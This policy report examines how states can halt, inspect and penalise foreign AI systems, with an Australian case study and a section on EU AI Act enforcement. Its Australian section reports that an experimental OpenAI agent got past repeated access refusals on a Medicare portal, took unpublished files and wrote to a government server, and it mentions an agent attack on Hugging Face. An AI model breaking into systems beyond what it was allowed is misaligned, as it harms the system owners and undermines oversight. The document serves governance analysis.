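# Can a state enforce AI rules on systems it does not control?

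## The three powers and where a foreign AI system can be reached

A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, can perform many different tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products. Companies in the United States and China build most of the strongest ones, and people nearly everywhere use them. A government in Nairobi or Canberra therefore faces systems trained by a foreign company that also owns the servers and the model weights (the numbers learned in training, which anyone with a copy can use to run the model). *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "AI middle powers" for places that host no developer at the frontier but still carry weight as markets or rule-makers. They have to govern models built elsewhere by companies they can neither license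 nor tax.

To enforce rules on an AI system it does not control, a state needs three powers: to halt access to the system, to examine independently how it works, and to punish its developer for false statements. A state may hold these powers to different degrees, with a good deal of one and none of another.

### What the powers consist of

Halt authority is the power to make a system unavailable, or to restrict its use, within a state's territory or everywhere. The mildest form is a warning, in which a regulator tells the public or its own civil servants to avoid a service that stays available. A geographic block cuts off users in one country only. In a market withdrawal, the company stops selling and supporting the product there, which also harms businesses that built on it. Deletion destroys the model for everyone. In a 2021 settlement, the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum,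 an American photo-storage company within its reach, to destroy face-recognition models developed with users' pictures. A state can issue a warning on its own and can order local companies to carry out a block, but withdrawal and deletion require the developer to comply, and no order can recover the copies of an open-weight model that people have downloaded.

Independent access means that a state, or an examiner it trusts, can test or inspect a system without relying on the developer's account. Documents barely qualify because the developer writes them, though they do record its claims. Testing through an API, the interface through which outsiders send requests to a model on someone else's servers, lets the examiner choose the questions and record the answers. But it does not prove which model answered, so a developer could give the examiner one version and the public another. In *Beyond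 Training*, Ansari (2026) reviewed the documentation of four vendors (Amazon's Bedrock, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's Vertex AI) and found that none lets an API customer cryptographically verify which model produced an answer and which protected environment it ran in. The hardware for this exists, and Ansari thinks vendors could comply within two to three years if a regulator demanded it.

Logs record what the system did with real users, which no test can reconstruct. Source code shows the filters, instructions and tools around the model. With the weights, an examiner can run the model without the developer watching, train away its refusals and measure what it can do without them. On-site inspection adds access to staff, internal test results and unreleased models.

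The third power is to punish misrepresentation, meaning a false, misleading or materially incomplete statement about a system, made to a regulator or the public. Penalties range from fines, to criminal liability for the company or its executives, to exclusion from the market. Exclusion is a halt used as a punishment, and it can hurt a company that has no local assets to collect a fine from. Punishment also requires some access, because if a developer's own safety report is the only evidence about a model, an outsider can hardly show that the report is false until an incident or a leak does so.

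### Rules that cross borders, officials who do not

Lawyers distinguish two kinds of jurisdiction. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the right to make rules, including rules about conduct abroad. Jurisdiction to enforce is the power to carry those rules out, for example by seizing a server or compelling a witness, and it normally stops at the border. The Permanent Court of International Justice drew this line in the *Lotus* case of 1927. A French steamer had struck a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing eight Turkish nationals, and Turkey prosecuted the French officer of the watch after the steamer docked in Constantinople. The court held that Turkey could apply its criminal law to the collision. It also held that no state may exercise its power on another state's territory unless a rule of international law allows it, but Turkey could try the officer without such a rule because he had come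 into port.

A state needs a ground to legislate for conduct abroad, and *Becoming Suspicious Across Borders* (Pavlidis, Chatzichristofis and Gavriil, 2026), an article on money-laundering surveillance, names three: effects, nationality and market access. Under the effects ground, a state claims authority because conduct abroad does harm at home. Nationality lets a state regulate its own companies wherever they operate, so it mostly serves the home state, where the developer or cloud provider is based and whose law binds it directly. Market access makes following local rules a condition of selling locally, and the EU's AI Act relies heavily on it. A state with no developer of its own has to rely on effects and market access.

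How much influence market access gives a state over foreign AI developers is disputed. Schwab and colleagues report an argument by Christoph (2026) that AI developers can comply market by market. On this argument, data-protection law forced firms to rebuild their systems, after which a second, laxer version made no economic sense, whereas an AI developer can sell the same model everywhere and vary only the paperwork. They also report an earlier, opposing argument by Iradukunda (2025) that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models becomes the worldwide baseline for its signatories, because its safety measures apply to the model itself and customising models for each market is too expensive. The answer probably depends on the rule. A company can satisfy a disclosure duty country by country, but removing a dangerous capability changes the product for everyone unless the company maintains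 two models.

### One query, from the phone to the data centre

Because officials cannot act abroad, a state needs a point of leverage, meaning something within its reach that the foreign company needs, such as customers, a subsidiary or a network. When a user in Nairobi types a question into a Californian company's chatbot, more than two countries may be involved. Ansari notes that a query can start in one jurisdiction, go to a provider headquartered in a second, and run in a data centre in a third on chips from a vendor in a fourth.

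In most countries, the app came from Apple's or Google's store. Either company can remove an app from a single country's store, and both have business to protect in most of the world, so a regulator can often order them to remove a chatbot's app even where its developer has no office. Removal stops new installations and updates, but copies already on phones usually keep working, and so does the website.

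The question then passes through a mobile operator, which holds a local licence and must obey local orders. The operator can refuse to translate the service's domain name into a network address, or drop traffic to that address. A virtual private network gets around both blocks by carrying the traffic through another country. Blocking an address can also cut off unrelated sites that share it.

If the user subscribes, a bank, card company or mobile-money service processes the payment, and a regulator can forbid local firms to do so. The developer then loses revenue, but the free version stays available.

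A local subsidiary of the developer is more useful to a regulator than any of these. It has staff, a bank account and a registered address where an authority can serve papers, and the authority can fine it or question its managers. But it may be only a sales office whose employees have no access to the weights or logs. It then cannot comply with an order to produce them unless the parent company cooperates.

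Often the user never deals with the developer. The user asks a bank's assistant a question, and the bank forwards it to the developer through an API. Because the state controls the bank's licence, it can tell the bank to stop doing this, to keep records, or to write audit rights into its contract with the developer. Schwab and colleagues describe two such arrangements. Guidance issued in 2026 by the central bank of the United Arab Emirates calls for qualified external parties to review the cybersecurity of outside AI suppliers every year. Japan's 2026 procurement guideline for generative AI requires verification before release and after each major model update, but only from firms that sell to the government.

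The model may run on a cloud company's machines. If the cloud region (a cluster of data centres serving one area) lies inside the state's territory, officials can physically reach the servers. The cloud company also has its own controls, separate from the developer's. Google runs its own classifier for suspected child-abuse imagery on pictures that customers send to Anthropic's models through Vertex AI, and for certain models it keeps logs of prompts and responses for sixty days regardless of the developer's retention rules. A regulator with power over Google could therefore seek records, or a shutdown of access through Vertex AI, without going through Anthropic. Very often, though, the region is outside the territory. In May 2026 Anthropic's own API offered two settings for where processing takes place, the United States or worldwide.

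Only the developer can do everything on the list: refuse connections from a country, suspend one customer, retire a version and hand over the weights. OpenAI already keeps a list of the countries it serves, so it could block a country without new technology. Kenyan officials cannot make the Californian company do so, though American officials may be able to. At the points closest to the user, a state can therefore halt use quickly but incompletely, and it gets almost no access to the system. Most of what an examiner would want to see is held by the developer, over which the state has the least power.

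### Twenty controls on a running model

Most existing thresholds in AI law concern the computing power used to train a model. Ansari's taxonomy lists twenty mechanisms that apply to inference, the stage at which a trained model answers requests. Six monitor inference, for example by counting the computation behind each query or recording which region served it. Seven verify that such records are true. Seven enforce rules, among them output filters, rate limits and an off-switch. Fifteen of the twenty use technology that at least one major vendor already runs commercially.

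Commercial use does not show that a mechanism is good enough for a regulator. Reporting the results of capability tests is one of the fifteen mechanisms in commercial use, but the reports depend on the developer's honesty, and no vendor signs them cryptographically. Ansari therefore rated each mechanism again against different adversaries. Against a state-level operator that runs models on its own machines, Ansari rated seventeen of the twenty mechanisms inadequate and three partial.

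A further set of ratings asks who could use each mechanism. For one state legislating alone, Ansari counts seven as central levers:

- per-query accounting
- identification of customers
- licensing of access
- output filters
- confinement of processing to a territory
- rate limits
- the off-switch

All seven bind a cooperative company that deploys a model inside the territory, but none reaches a foreign provider that does not sell there. Cloud platforms have ten levers, more than any other actor Ansari considers, because they control the machines that handle every request they route. This makes the cloud company an attractive target for a regulator that cannot reach the developer, provided the model runs in a commercial cloud. Ansari also argues that states in much of the world have effective leverage only at deployment, since training happens elsewhere.

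These ratings are one person's judgements. A second rater scored seven of the twenty mechanisms for readiness and agreed exactly on five, but nobody checked the ratings by adversary or by type of regulator. The conclusion about absent foreign providers depends little on the scoring, since it follows from the territorial limit on enforcement. It does not cover network blocks or app-store removals, which are not among the twenty mechanisms, so a state that cannot govern how a foreign model runs may still be able to stop many of its own users from reaching it.

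### How little binding law reaches the model

Existing law is less developed than the technology. Schwab and colleagues surveyed the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions, including Australia, Brazil, India, Kenya, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. They did so partly to test Anton Leicht's argument that countries without a frontier developer cannot realistically constrain those that have one and should concentrate on how AI is deployed. Five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and regulators' publications for instruments adopted by 30 July 2026, and used an eight-step test to decide which of them concerned general-purpose AI.

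The team then coded each relevant section as one provision, recording its legal force, who bears the duty and the consequences of a breach. The coding covered four areas: systemic risk assessment, evaluation and verification, prohibitions and monitoring of breaches, and reporting of serious incidents. When a completed search found nothing, the team recorded a confirmed absence. The result was 101 instruments and 382 provisions, of which 22 percent are in binding law.

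Very few of those bind a developer. The survey has 136 provisions on evaluation, the area closest to independent access. Six are binding, and four of those require somebody to carry out an evaluation. Two of the four, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's Framework Act, place that duty on the company that built the model. According to the paper's abstract, no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a developer, so the number of such duties is one or two, depending on how one reads the Korean article. Ninety of the 136 provisions provide for self-assessment, and only thirty allow for an independent third party.

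Prohibitions are the closest thing in the survey to halt authority, but most concern what people do with a system. Only 24 of the 127 address what a system can do, and about a fifth of those 24 are binding. Three binding provisions in force require providers to report incidents, and all three are from the EU. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office has the power to act on its findings. Readiness scores for 24 countries in the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) also show that fewer than 30 percent had reasonably stable arrangements for controlling deployment or for reporting incidents.

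The survey probably understates what states can do. It leaves out defence and national-security instruments, as well as general statutes that do not address general-purpose AI, although a data-protection or consumer authority may well use such a statute against a chatbot company. It has no category for false statements. It also codes the wording of texts rather than how they are applied, and one Japanese expert told the researchers that companies treat a ministry's guidance as an order. On paper, the pattern fits Leicht's view, since binding duties fall mainly on deployers, platforms and supervised firms. Only actual attempts can show whether a state could get more out of a foreign developer.

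For each attempt, the first question is which of the three powers the state obtained and to what degree, since blocking new downloads is very different from inspecting the weights. The second is whether the state had leverage through the company's customers, subsidiary, cloud host or home state, or the company simply agreed. The third is how long it took from the decision to act until the service stopped, the examiner started work or the money arrived. The last is who bore the burden, whether users who lost a service, a treasury that funded years of litigation, or a government that had to answer to the developer's home state.

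## Australia and the OpenAI agent that entered a Medicare portal

In June 2026 an AI agent run by OpenAI, the Californian company behind ChatGPT, broke into an Australian government website. An agent is a model that carries out a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser. The website publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and belongs to Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare. Most disputes over foreign AI concern a service that people in the country use, but nobody in Australia was using this agent. The government learned of the break-in only because OpenAI wrote to it.

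### Ninety-two days

On 23 November 2026 Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled in parliament almost a hundred pages of emails and text messages about the incident, at the request of Senator Fatima Payman. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), published in Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, arranges them into a timeline.

The agent was an experimental model that OpenAI used for internal training and evaluation, without the full safeguards of its public products. Its task was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). Between 4 and 5 a.m. Canberra time on 19 June, it tried and failed to get unpublished data from another government body, the Australian Institute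 of Health and Welfare. (It was still 18 June in California, the date Prime Minister Anthony Albanese has used.) It then tried the Medicare site, which refused it access several times before it found a way in, as the German news agency dpa reported in Rhein-Zeitung's *Nach OpenAI-Vorfall*. It retrieved public and unpublished files and wrote files to an internal server.

OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached patient records or personal information, and Albanese called the direct consequences minor. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), a blog post that draws on the Guardian's coverage, reports that the agent accessed three systems besides the Medicare site in June.

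OpenAI did not notice the incident at the time. Its security team had recorded it by 12 August, after searching through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". By then the company was also dealing with its agents' July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

At 2.42am on 10 September OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia uses to collect security tips from the public. The email reported a vulnerability, outlined what the model had done on the server and offered a briefing with supporting evidence. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier that month, but the government was not formally told of the breach until a week after the meeting, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

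Services Australia staff found the email in a daily sweep of the inbox on the afternoon of 11 September, almost 36 hours after it arrived, and began checking the claim after the weekend. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and notified the Australian Cyber Security Centre the same day. Word reached the Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the Australian AI Safety Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, nine days after the email arrived. The messages also show staffers worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready.

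The Prime Minister's office learned of the break-in about 92 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover it, then knew for at least 29 days before telling Australia. The information took another nine days to pass through the Australian government to the Prime Minister's office.

### A model that Australia could not switch off

The usual points of leverage, such as app stores and mobile operators, were no help because the agent was operating from outside Australia and had no users there to cut off. Blocking ChatGPT would have taken a product away from Australians without stopping the experimental model, which ran in OpenAI's own systems. Only the company or its home state could have stopped it. OpenAI postponed the release of a new model over safety concerns a few days after the breaches became public, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale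 pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, but that was the company's own choice.

Australia controlled its own computer systems. Services Australia was already repairing and hardening the portal on 14 September, one working day after its staff opened the email. CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reports that before the end of the month the government had ordered departments to urgently review outdated computer systems. These steps need no cooperation from anyone abroad and also protect against human intruders, but they don't change how a foreign company trains its agents.

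The state had independent access to only part of the evidence. Services Australia could examine its own server, and it established that the agent had written files there. It could not see the agent's instructions, the record of its steps, the safeguards OpenAI had left out, or the other runs in which models had behaved similarly. The government relied on OpenAI's account of the company's intentions and of when it discovered the incident. It also relied on OpenAI to tell it that there was anything to investigate, since the agency had the server for 83 days and did not report an intrusion.

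Australia did not use the third power, punishment. HeadTopics reports that the Australian Federal Police told a parliamentary inquiry they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. This is a weak reason, because the victim was a government agency and the government could have made the report itself. In September Albanese had said that he was considering "possible law-enforcement and legislative responses", according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026), but only the legislative ones followed.

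Whether OpenAI broke the law is unsettled, and no court has had the chance to decide. HeadTopics states that the agent broke no current law. Arab48's *اختراق نفّذه وكيل ذكاء اصطناعي يدفع أستراليا إلى تشديد قواعد السلامة* (2026), citing the Associated Press, calls the question unclear, and Albanese gave no direct answer when a journalist asked him. The difficulty is probably intent, since hacking offences fit a person who means to get into a system without permission, and OpenAI says nobody there meant to. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, seemed to have this gap in mind when he said that nobody should be able to argue they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, which has a sponsorship agreement with OpenAI, objected that Australia would prosecute humans for such hacking.

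There was no obvious misrepresentation to punish either. The government complained that OpenAI had written late and to the wrong address, not that it had written anything false. At a hearing of parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in October, OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged that they can currently choose whether to report break-ins by their agents, and both welcomed a legal duty to do so, according to Okaz's *أستراليا تفرض رقابة مشددة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to the committee for the agents' access to government websites. The company had already conceded on 29 September that it should have handled its response better, and Altman had admitted to problems with its protocols.

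Those admissions did OpenAI little harm, because they concerned facts the government already had and exposed the company to no penalty. Walsh wrote on 7 October that the committee should have asked Kwon harder questions. Brookes (2026) reports in *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing* that when Walsh appeared two weeks later, the deputy chair, Senator Jonathon Duniam, demanded to know why he had not supplied such questions.

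### What the government has accepted, and what it will only consider

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led a rapid review of the incident. The *Terms of Reference*, which PM&C released on 24 September, covered reporting requirements, AI firms' duties to cooperate during an incident, and whether existing offences and penalties deter enough. Services Australia, whose portal and inbox were both involved, took part in the review.

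On 10 November Albanese published the reviewers' 18 recommendations and accepted all of them. He withheld the report itself, suggesting that national security was the reason. Several of the important recommendations commit the government only to considering or exploring a measure. In Recommendation 3 the reviewers ask the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", which would cover agents' cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour, meaning conduct that departs from what the developer intended. In Recommendation 4 they ask officials to explore ways of supporting timely reports, including legal protection for companies that disclose incidents and near misses.

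Under Recommendation 8, the Attorney-General's Department is to consider two criminal law options with the federal police and other agencies. One is criminal penalties for egregious breaches of regulation. The other is a separate "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply to a company that develops a model which engages in harmful conduct, if the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". HeadTopics reported that the government had agreed to create this offence, but so far the government has agreed only to consider it.

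Independent evaluation and the new regulator have firmer backing because ministers announced plans for both the same day. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the regulator could penalise companies that breach safety obligations, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to notify the government quickly of cyber incidents. The AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks. Four further obligations cover security controls, management of serious risks, published safety frameworks and adaptation to new standards. Press accounts differ on how settled the obligations are. dpa described six binding requirements, while the Guardian described six that the government would consider.

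The Joint Select Committee delivered its final report, *Artificial Intelligence – the Australian way*, later in November. Its 46 recommendations have no legal force, and the government has yet to decide on them. By early December the main measures stood as follows.

| Measure | Origin | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Duty on a developer to report break-ins by its own agents | None | No such law; companies decide for themselves |
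| AI safety regulator with power to impose penalties | Ministers, 10 November | Government policy, awaiting legislation |
| Rapid notification of incidents and independent evaluation of models | Ministers, 10 November | Government policy, awaiting legislation |
| Fixed deadline for reporting incidents and misaligned behaviour | Rapid review | Accepted for consideration |
| "Failure to prevent" offence | Rapid review | Accepted for consideration |
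| Evaluators stationed inside AI labs | Joint Select Committee | Recommendation only |
| Testing of offshore labs through the safety institutes' network | Joint Select Committee | Recommendation only |
| Limits on using reported information for penalties | Committee; similar idea in the rapid review | Recommendation; related options under study |

The government intends to put the obligations into national AI standards. Albanese said these were due by the end of 2026 and would set out a proper way to notify the government of incidents. On 2 December, the law firm Piper Alderman still called them "proposed" in *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). Even if the standards appear on time, the government does not plan to bring its AI bill to parliament until 2027, and it has not said how large the penalties would be or when they would begin.

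### How the proposals would reach a company that trains abroad

Piper Alderman describes the planned rules as binding frontier AI companies "operating in Australia". The government is therefore relying on companies wanting access to the Australian market, which matters to OpenAI because it sells to Australians and has a partner there for a large data centre. A duty that covered only products would not have applied to the June incident, because the agent was never for sale. To cover such incidents, the law would have to apply to everything the company runs, including experimental models on American servers. A developer with no Australian business could ignore such a law with little consequence.

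A reporting deadline would have shortened part of the delay. Australian law already requires firms to disclose an intrusion within 72 hours, and policy experts told Reuters that the AI rule might mirror it. A 72-hour clock starting when OpenAI discovered the incident would have required notice by 15 August, at least 26 days before the email. A prescribed channel might also have saved some of the nine days in Canberra. Neither measure would have shortened the weeks before OpenAI discovered the incident. That would require a duty on companies to monitor their own agents, and the committee recommends active risk monitoring for frontier labs.

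A reporting duty is also hard to enforce when only the company that must report knows about the incident. If Services Australia had never noticed the intrusion and OpenAI had never written, nobody could have punished OpenAI for failing to report it. This is the argument for the protection the committee proposes. Australia already has limited-use rules, which restrict what authorities may do with information that companies give them about a cyber incident. The committee would extend these rules so that regulators could not base penalties on what companies must report about possible unauthorised activity. Regulators could still investigate independently and impose penalties based on what they found.

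The protection gives a company less reason to hide an incident, but it could also leave a regulator with very little evidence. Nearly everything Australia knows about the June break-in began with OpenAI's email. Without that email, a regulator would have had to build its case from Services Australia's server records and whatever it could demand from OpenAI. The law could preserve the incentive to report without granting an amnesty by protecting the account of the incident while still penalising a report that is late, false or incomplete. It would have to state this exception explicitly, since the date of a report is itself part of what the company has told the authorities.

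Independent evaluation would not have caught this agent if the examiners had tested only released products. The committee envisages embedded evaluators, outside examiners with "employee-like access" to a lab's systems and activities, which Anthropic and OpenAI had promised in September to accept voluntarily. These evaluators could see unreleased models and internal incident files, far more than Australia saw in this case. But OpenAI found the Medicare break-in only by searching billions of runs, so evaluators would also need the right to run similar searches or receive alerts from the company's own monitoring.

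Australian officials cannot station anyone in a Californian office without consent, so the committee suggests that labs training offshore could meet the requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes and related organisations. Australia would rely on, say, a British or American examiner where it could not send its own. This is probably the committee's most workable idea for a middle-sized country, because each state would not need to build a full testing team and labs would not have to host dozens of them. But most of these institutes test with the developer's agreement, and the network has no power to obtain more access than developers grant. Australia would add the threat of a penalty for companies that refuse, but it would still depend on a foreign institute's willingness to share what it found.

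The "failure to prevent" offence would have the widest reach on paper. It would apply to harm done in Australia wherever the company trained the model, and liability would depend on the precautions the company took, so prosecutors would not need to show that anyone intended the break-in. In the June case, a court would have to decide whether it was reasonable to give an experimental agent internet access without the usual safeguards, but the evidence and the people who made that decision are in California. An Australian court could fine a company with assets or revenue in Australia. It could do much less about executives who stayed outside Australia, although Walsh argues that only their personal liability would work, because the companies are too rich for fines to hurt. Albanese did not directly answer whether the June incident would have breached the proposed laws.

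Officials also want more of the AI industry to operate in Australia. The reviewers urge the government to encourage frontier companies to set up research, training and safety work there, and the committee recommends early access for Australian agencies where frontier training occurs in the country. If a lab trained a model in Sydney, an inspector with a warrant could search it. So far, the companies have only plans for data centres. OpenAI has partnered with the Australian firm NextDC on a 612-megawatt facility in Sydney, and Anthropic has a local partner for a 2.16-gigawatt one in Queensland. In September both projects were still awaiting government clearance.

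### Money, investment and government power

Nobody has yet said who would do the testing. Prins Ralston, who heads the Australian Computer Society, asked where the qualified people were in the government's plan and how anyone would know they were capable. The reviewers ask the AI Safety Institute to consider what capacity it needs, and the committee wants more funding for the institute. The Australian Academy of Science complains in *Australia must leverage the benefits of the AI boom* that the committee offers no way to pay for the public computing infrastructure it calls essential. The academy proposes a 2.5 percent levy on the revenue of AI companies and data-centre operators, which would also make Australia a more expensive place for them to build.

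The worry about investment also applies to the criminal proposals. Economists estimate that the data-centre build-out will be worth A$150 billion by 2030, and HeadTopics' *Australia AI Security Review Mandates Incident Reporting and Local Datacenters* points out that threatening to jail AI executives may discourage them from approving projects. But these projects need planning approval, which gives Australia leverage over the companies. Abigail Boyd, a Greens member of the New South Wales parliament who chairs an inquiry into data centres, wants planners to consider the social harms of AI when they decide on applications. Governments could use this leverage openly now, before any AI bill passes, by publishing the conditions for approval. If they applied it case by case instead, officials could use a planning decision to punish a company for conduct that no law forbids.

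The government's own record is some reason for caution about giving it more discretion. It wants companies to publish their safety frameworks, but it has not published its own review. The committee sent its early recommendations to Albanese in a letter on 12 October, and The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reports accusations that the government had vetted the letter. A future regulator might also have to judge incidents in which a poorly defended government website was part of the problem. The standing parliamentary committee on AI that the committee has proposed would be a partial check, and Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* describes it alongside the planned regulator.

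Washington may object as well. The Trump administration has reacted angrily to Australia's ban on social media for under-16s and its levies on platforms that carry Australian news, and it denounced a plan to make companies responsible for users' safety as censorship. Henry Fraser, a technology law researcher at Queensland University of Technology, said in September that Australian ministers either did not expect an American backlash or had decided that public concern at home outweighed it. A reporting duty is unlikely to provoke much backlash, since OpenAI and Anthropic both say they would welcome one. Prosecuting an American company for the behaviour of a model it trained in America would be more likely to do so.

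## The EU AI Act and model developers outside Europe

The European Union already has most of the powers that Australia's government hopes to legislate for. The AI Act, adopted in June 2024, applies directly in every member state. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models through a department called the AI Office. The Commission may demand documents from a developer, test its models, ask it to take a model off the European market, and fine it. It has held these powers since 2 August 2026, but by 4 December it had only sent questions to developers.

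### Which developers the Act covers

Under Article 2, the Act covers any company (a "provider") that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A developer in San Francisco or Hangzhou that offers API access to a firm in Lyon has the same duties as a developer in Paris, even if access is free. For AI systems, meaning finished products such as recruitment tools, the Act also covers foreign companies when people in the EU use the output. It has no such rule for models on their own, so a model kept off the EU market is largely outside the Act.

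Every provider must keep technical documentation, give information to the companies that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which are capable enough that harm from them could spread widely through the EU's market or society. Their providers must test them, assess and reduce the risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), these duties apply from 2 August 2025. Providers of models that were on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to a later set of answers by the Commission (2025).

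The duties are lighter for open-source models. A developer that publishes the weights under a licence letting anyone use, modify and distribute the model does not have to prepare the technical documentation. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded Issue 8* (2024) explains that it also does not have to prepare the information for companies that build on the model. It must still have the copyright policy and the training summary. Models with systemic risk are not exempt, so Chinese and American companies that release the strongest open-weight models must meet the full duties.

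Open weights also make it easier for the Commission to test a model and harder to withdraw it from use. The Commission can download the model and test it without asking anyone. But a recall would leave downloaded copies in use and do little more than remove the model from official channels and discourage European companies from using it.

### The representative in Europe

A provider based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before placing a model on the market there. Friedl (2025), a lawyer at Taylor Wessing, notes that EU law already uses such representatives for data protection, online platforms and medical devices. The representative can be any person or company in the EU that accepts a written mandate, according to Stephenson Harwood's *The Role of the Authorised Representative under the EU AI Act*. It need not be part of the provider's corporate group,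 and some firms offer this service commercially.

The representative's tasks are mostly paperwork. It must check that the provider has prepared the technical documentation, keep a copy for ten years, give it to the AI Office on request and cooperate with the office's actions, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded Issue 9* (2024). Under *Article 54*, the AI Office may address the representative instead of the provider, so a developer cannot avoid the Commission's letters by having no European office. The representative must also resign if it has reason to believe that the provider is breaking the Act, and must immediately tell the AI Office why.

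This last duty gives the Commission an unusual source of information, because a commercial representative has its own reputation to protect. But when the representative resigns, the Commission loses its contact in Europe just when it most needs one, although a provider that keeps selling without a replacement breaches the Act.

If the representative is only a compliance firm that holds the developer's documents, it cannot give the Commission model weights, change how a model behaves or switch it off. Articles 91 and 92 both place the duty to answer on the provider "or its representative", but the fines in Article 101 apply only to providers. For high-risk AI systems, another article allows fines on representatives too. An EU subsidiary would give the Commission more leverage, but the Act does not require a developer to have one.

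### Asking questions and testing models

Under Article 91, the Commission may request the documentation that a provider must keep and any other information it needs to judge whether the provider complies. A request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A provider may answer through its lawyers but remains fully responsible for what they write.

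Under Article 92, the AI Office may test a model itself to check a provider's compliance if the information it obtained under Article 91 was not enough. It may also do so to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel of independent experts that advises it. It must first consult the AI Board, which is made up of representatives of the member states. The Act describes the Office's access to the model rather vaguely, as "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

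The details are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which the Commission adopted on 20 July 2026 and which took effect on 10 August. The access may extend to:

- an API
- source code
- the model weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the means to inspect and modify the system's state while it runs
- every level of access that the provider gives its own employees

The provider must not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission may also require it to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the tests. Otherwise, the developer could see the test questions and prepare its model for them.

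On paper, this is more access than any safety institute has been able to demand, and it would solve most of the problems with testing only through an API. But Articles 91 to 93 do not let Commission officials search a provider's offices, so the officials depend on the provider to open its systems. A provider that refuses risks a fine.

A provider might also challenge the implementing regulation's list, arguing that it goes beyond the Act, which mentions source code but not weights. The argument doesn't look strong, since the Act's phrase "further appropriate technical means" is broad and the evaluation concerns the model's weights. A challenge could still delay an evaluation.

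### Keeping a model off the market

Article 93 of the Act allows the Commission to "request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and a provider that ignores the request can face a fine. The Commission may also ask a provider to meet its duties on documentation and representation, or to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about it. A request to withdraw a model does not require such a concern. It need only be "necessary and appropriate", so on the wording alone the Commission could ask for a withdrawal with less evidence than it needs to ask for a safeguard. A court would probably still require the evidence, under the EU's general principle that measures must be proportionate.

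The provider can also offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. This may be the most likely outcome for a foreign developer, since it avoids both withdrawing its model and being found in breach of the Act.

In urgent cases, the implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures by decision, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It may do so if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests and the provider appears at first sight to have broken the Act. This is the closest thing the EU has to an emergency stop, but its legal basis is less secure than that of the rest of the enforcement regime. The Act authorised the Commission to adopt "detailed arrangements" for evaluations and procedural safeguards for fines, and a company barred from a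 market of some 450 million people would surely ask a court whether that authority includes a power to ban models.

None of these measures works outside the EU. A developer that withdraws a model from Europe can keep selling it elsewhere and running it in its own laboratories. Only the developer's home state can stop a model everywhere, as the United States did with two Anthropic models in June 2026.

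### What a refusal or a misleading answer can cost

Under Article 101, the Commission may fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, fails to answer a request or gives a misleading answer, ignores a request under Article 93, or refuses access for an evaluation. The fine can be up to 3 percent of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

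The maximum fine is 3 percent of a provider's turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A provider with a turnover of €20 billion can be fined up to €600 million. For a company with a turnover of €200 million, 3 percent would be €6 million, so the maximum is €15 million, or 7.5 percent of its turnover. Using the previous year's turnover favours fast-growing companies. If the €20 billion company is on course for €60 billion this year, its maximum fine is 1 percent of its current revenue, or less than four days' worth.

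The Act's heaviest fines, up to 7 percent or €35 million, are for practices it prohibits. A developer that considers its weights its most valuable asset might well prefer a 3 percent fine to handing them over. The Commission could then ask it to withdraw the model, and for most companies losing the European market would cost much more than the fine. Article 101 also mentions periodic penalty payments, which normally grow with each day of delay, but sets no rate for them.

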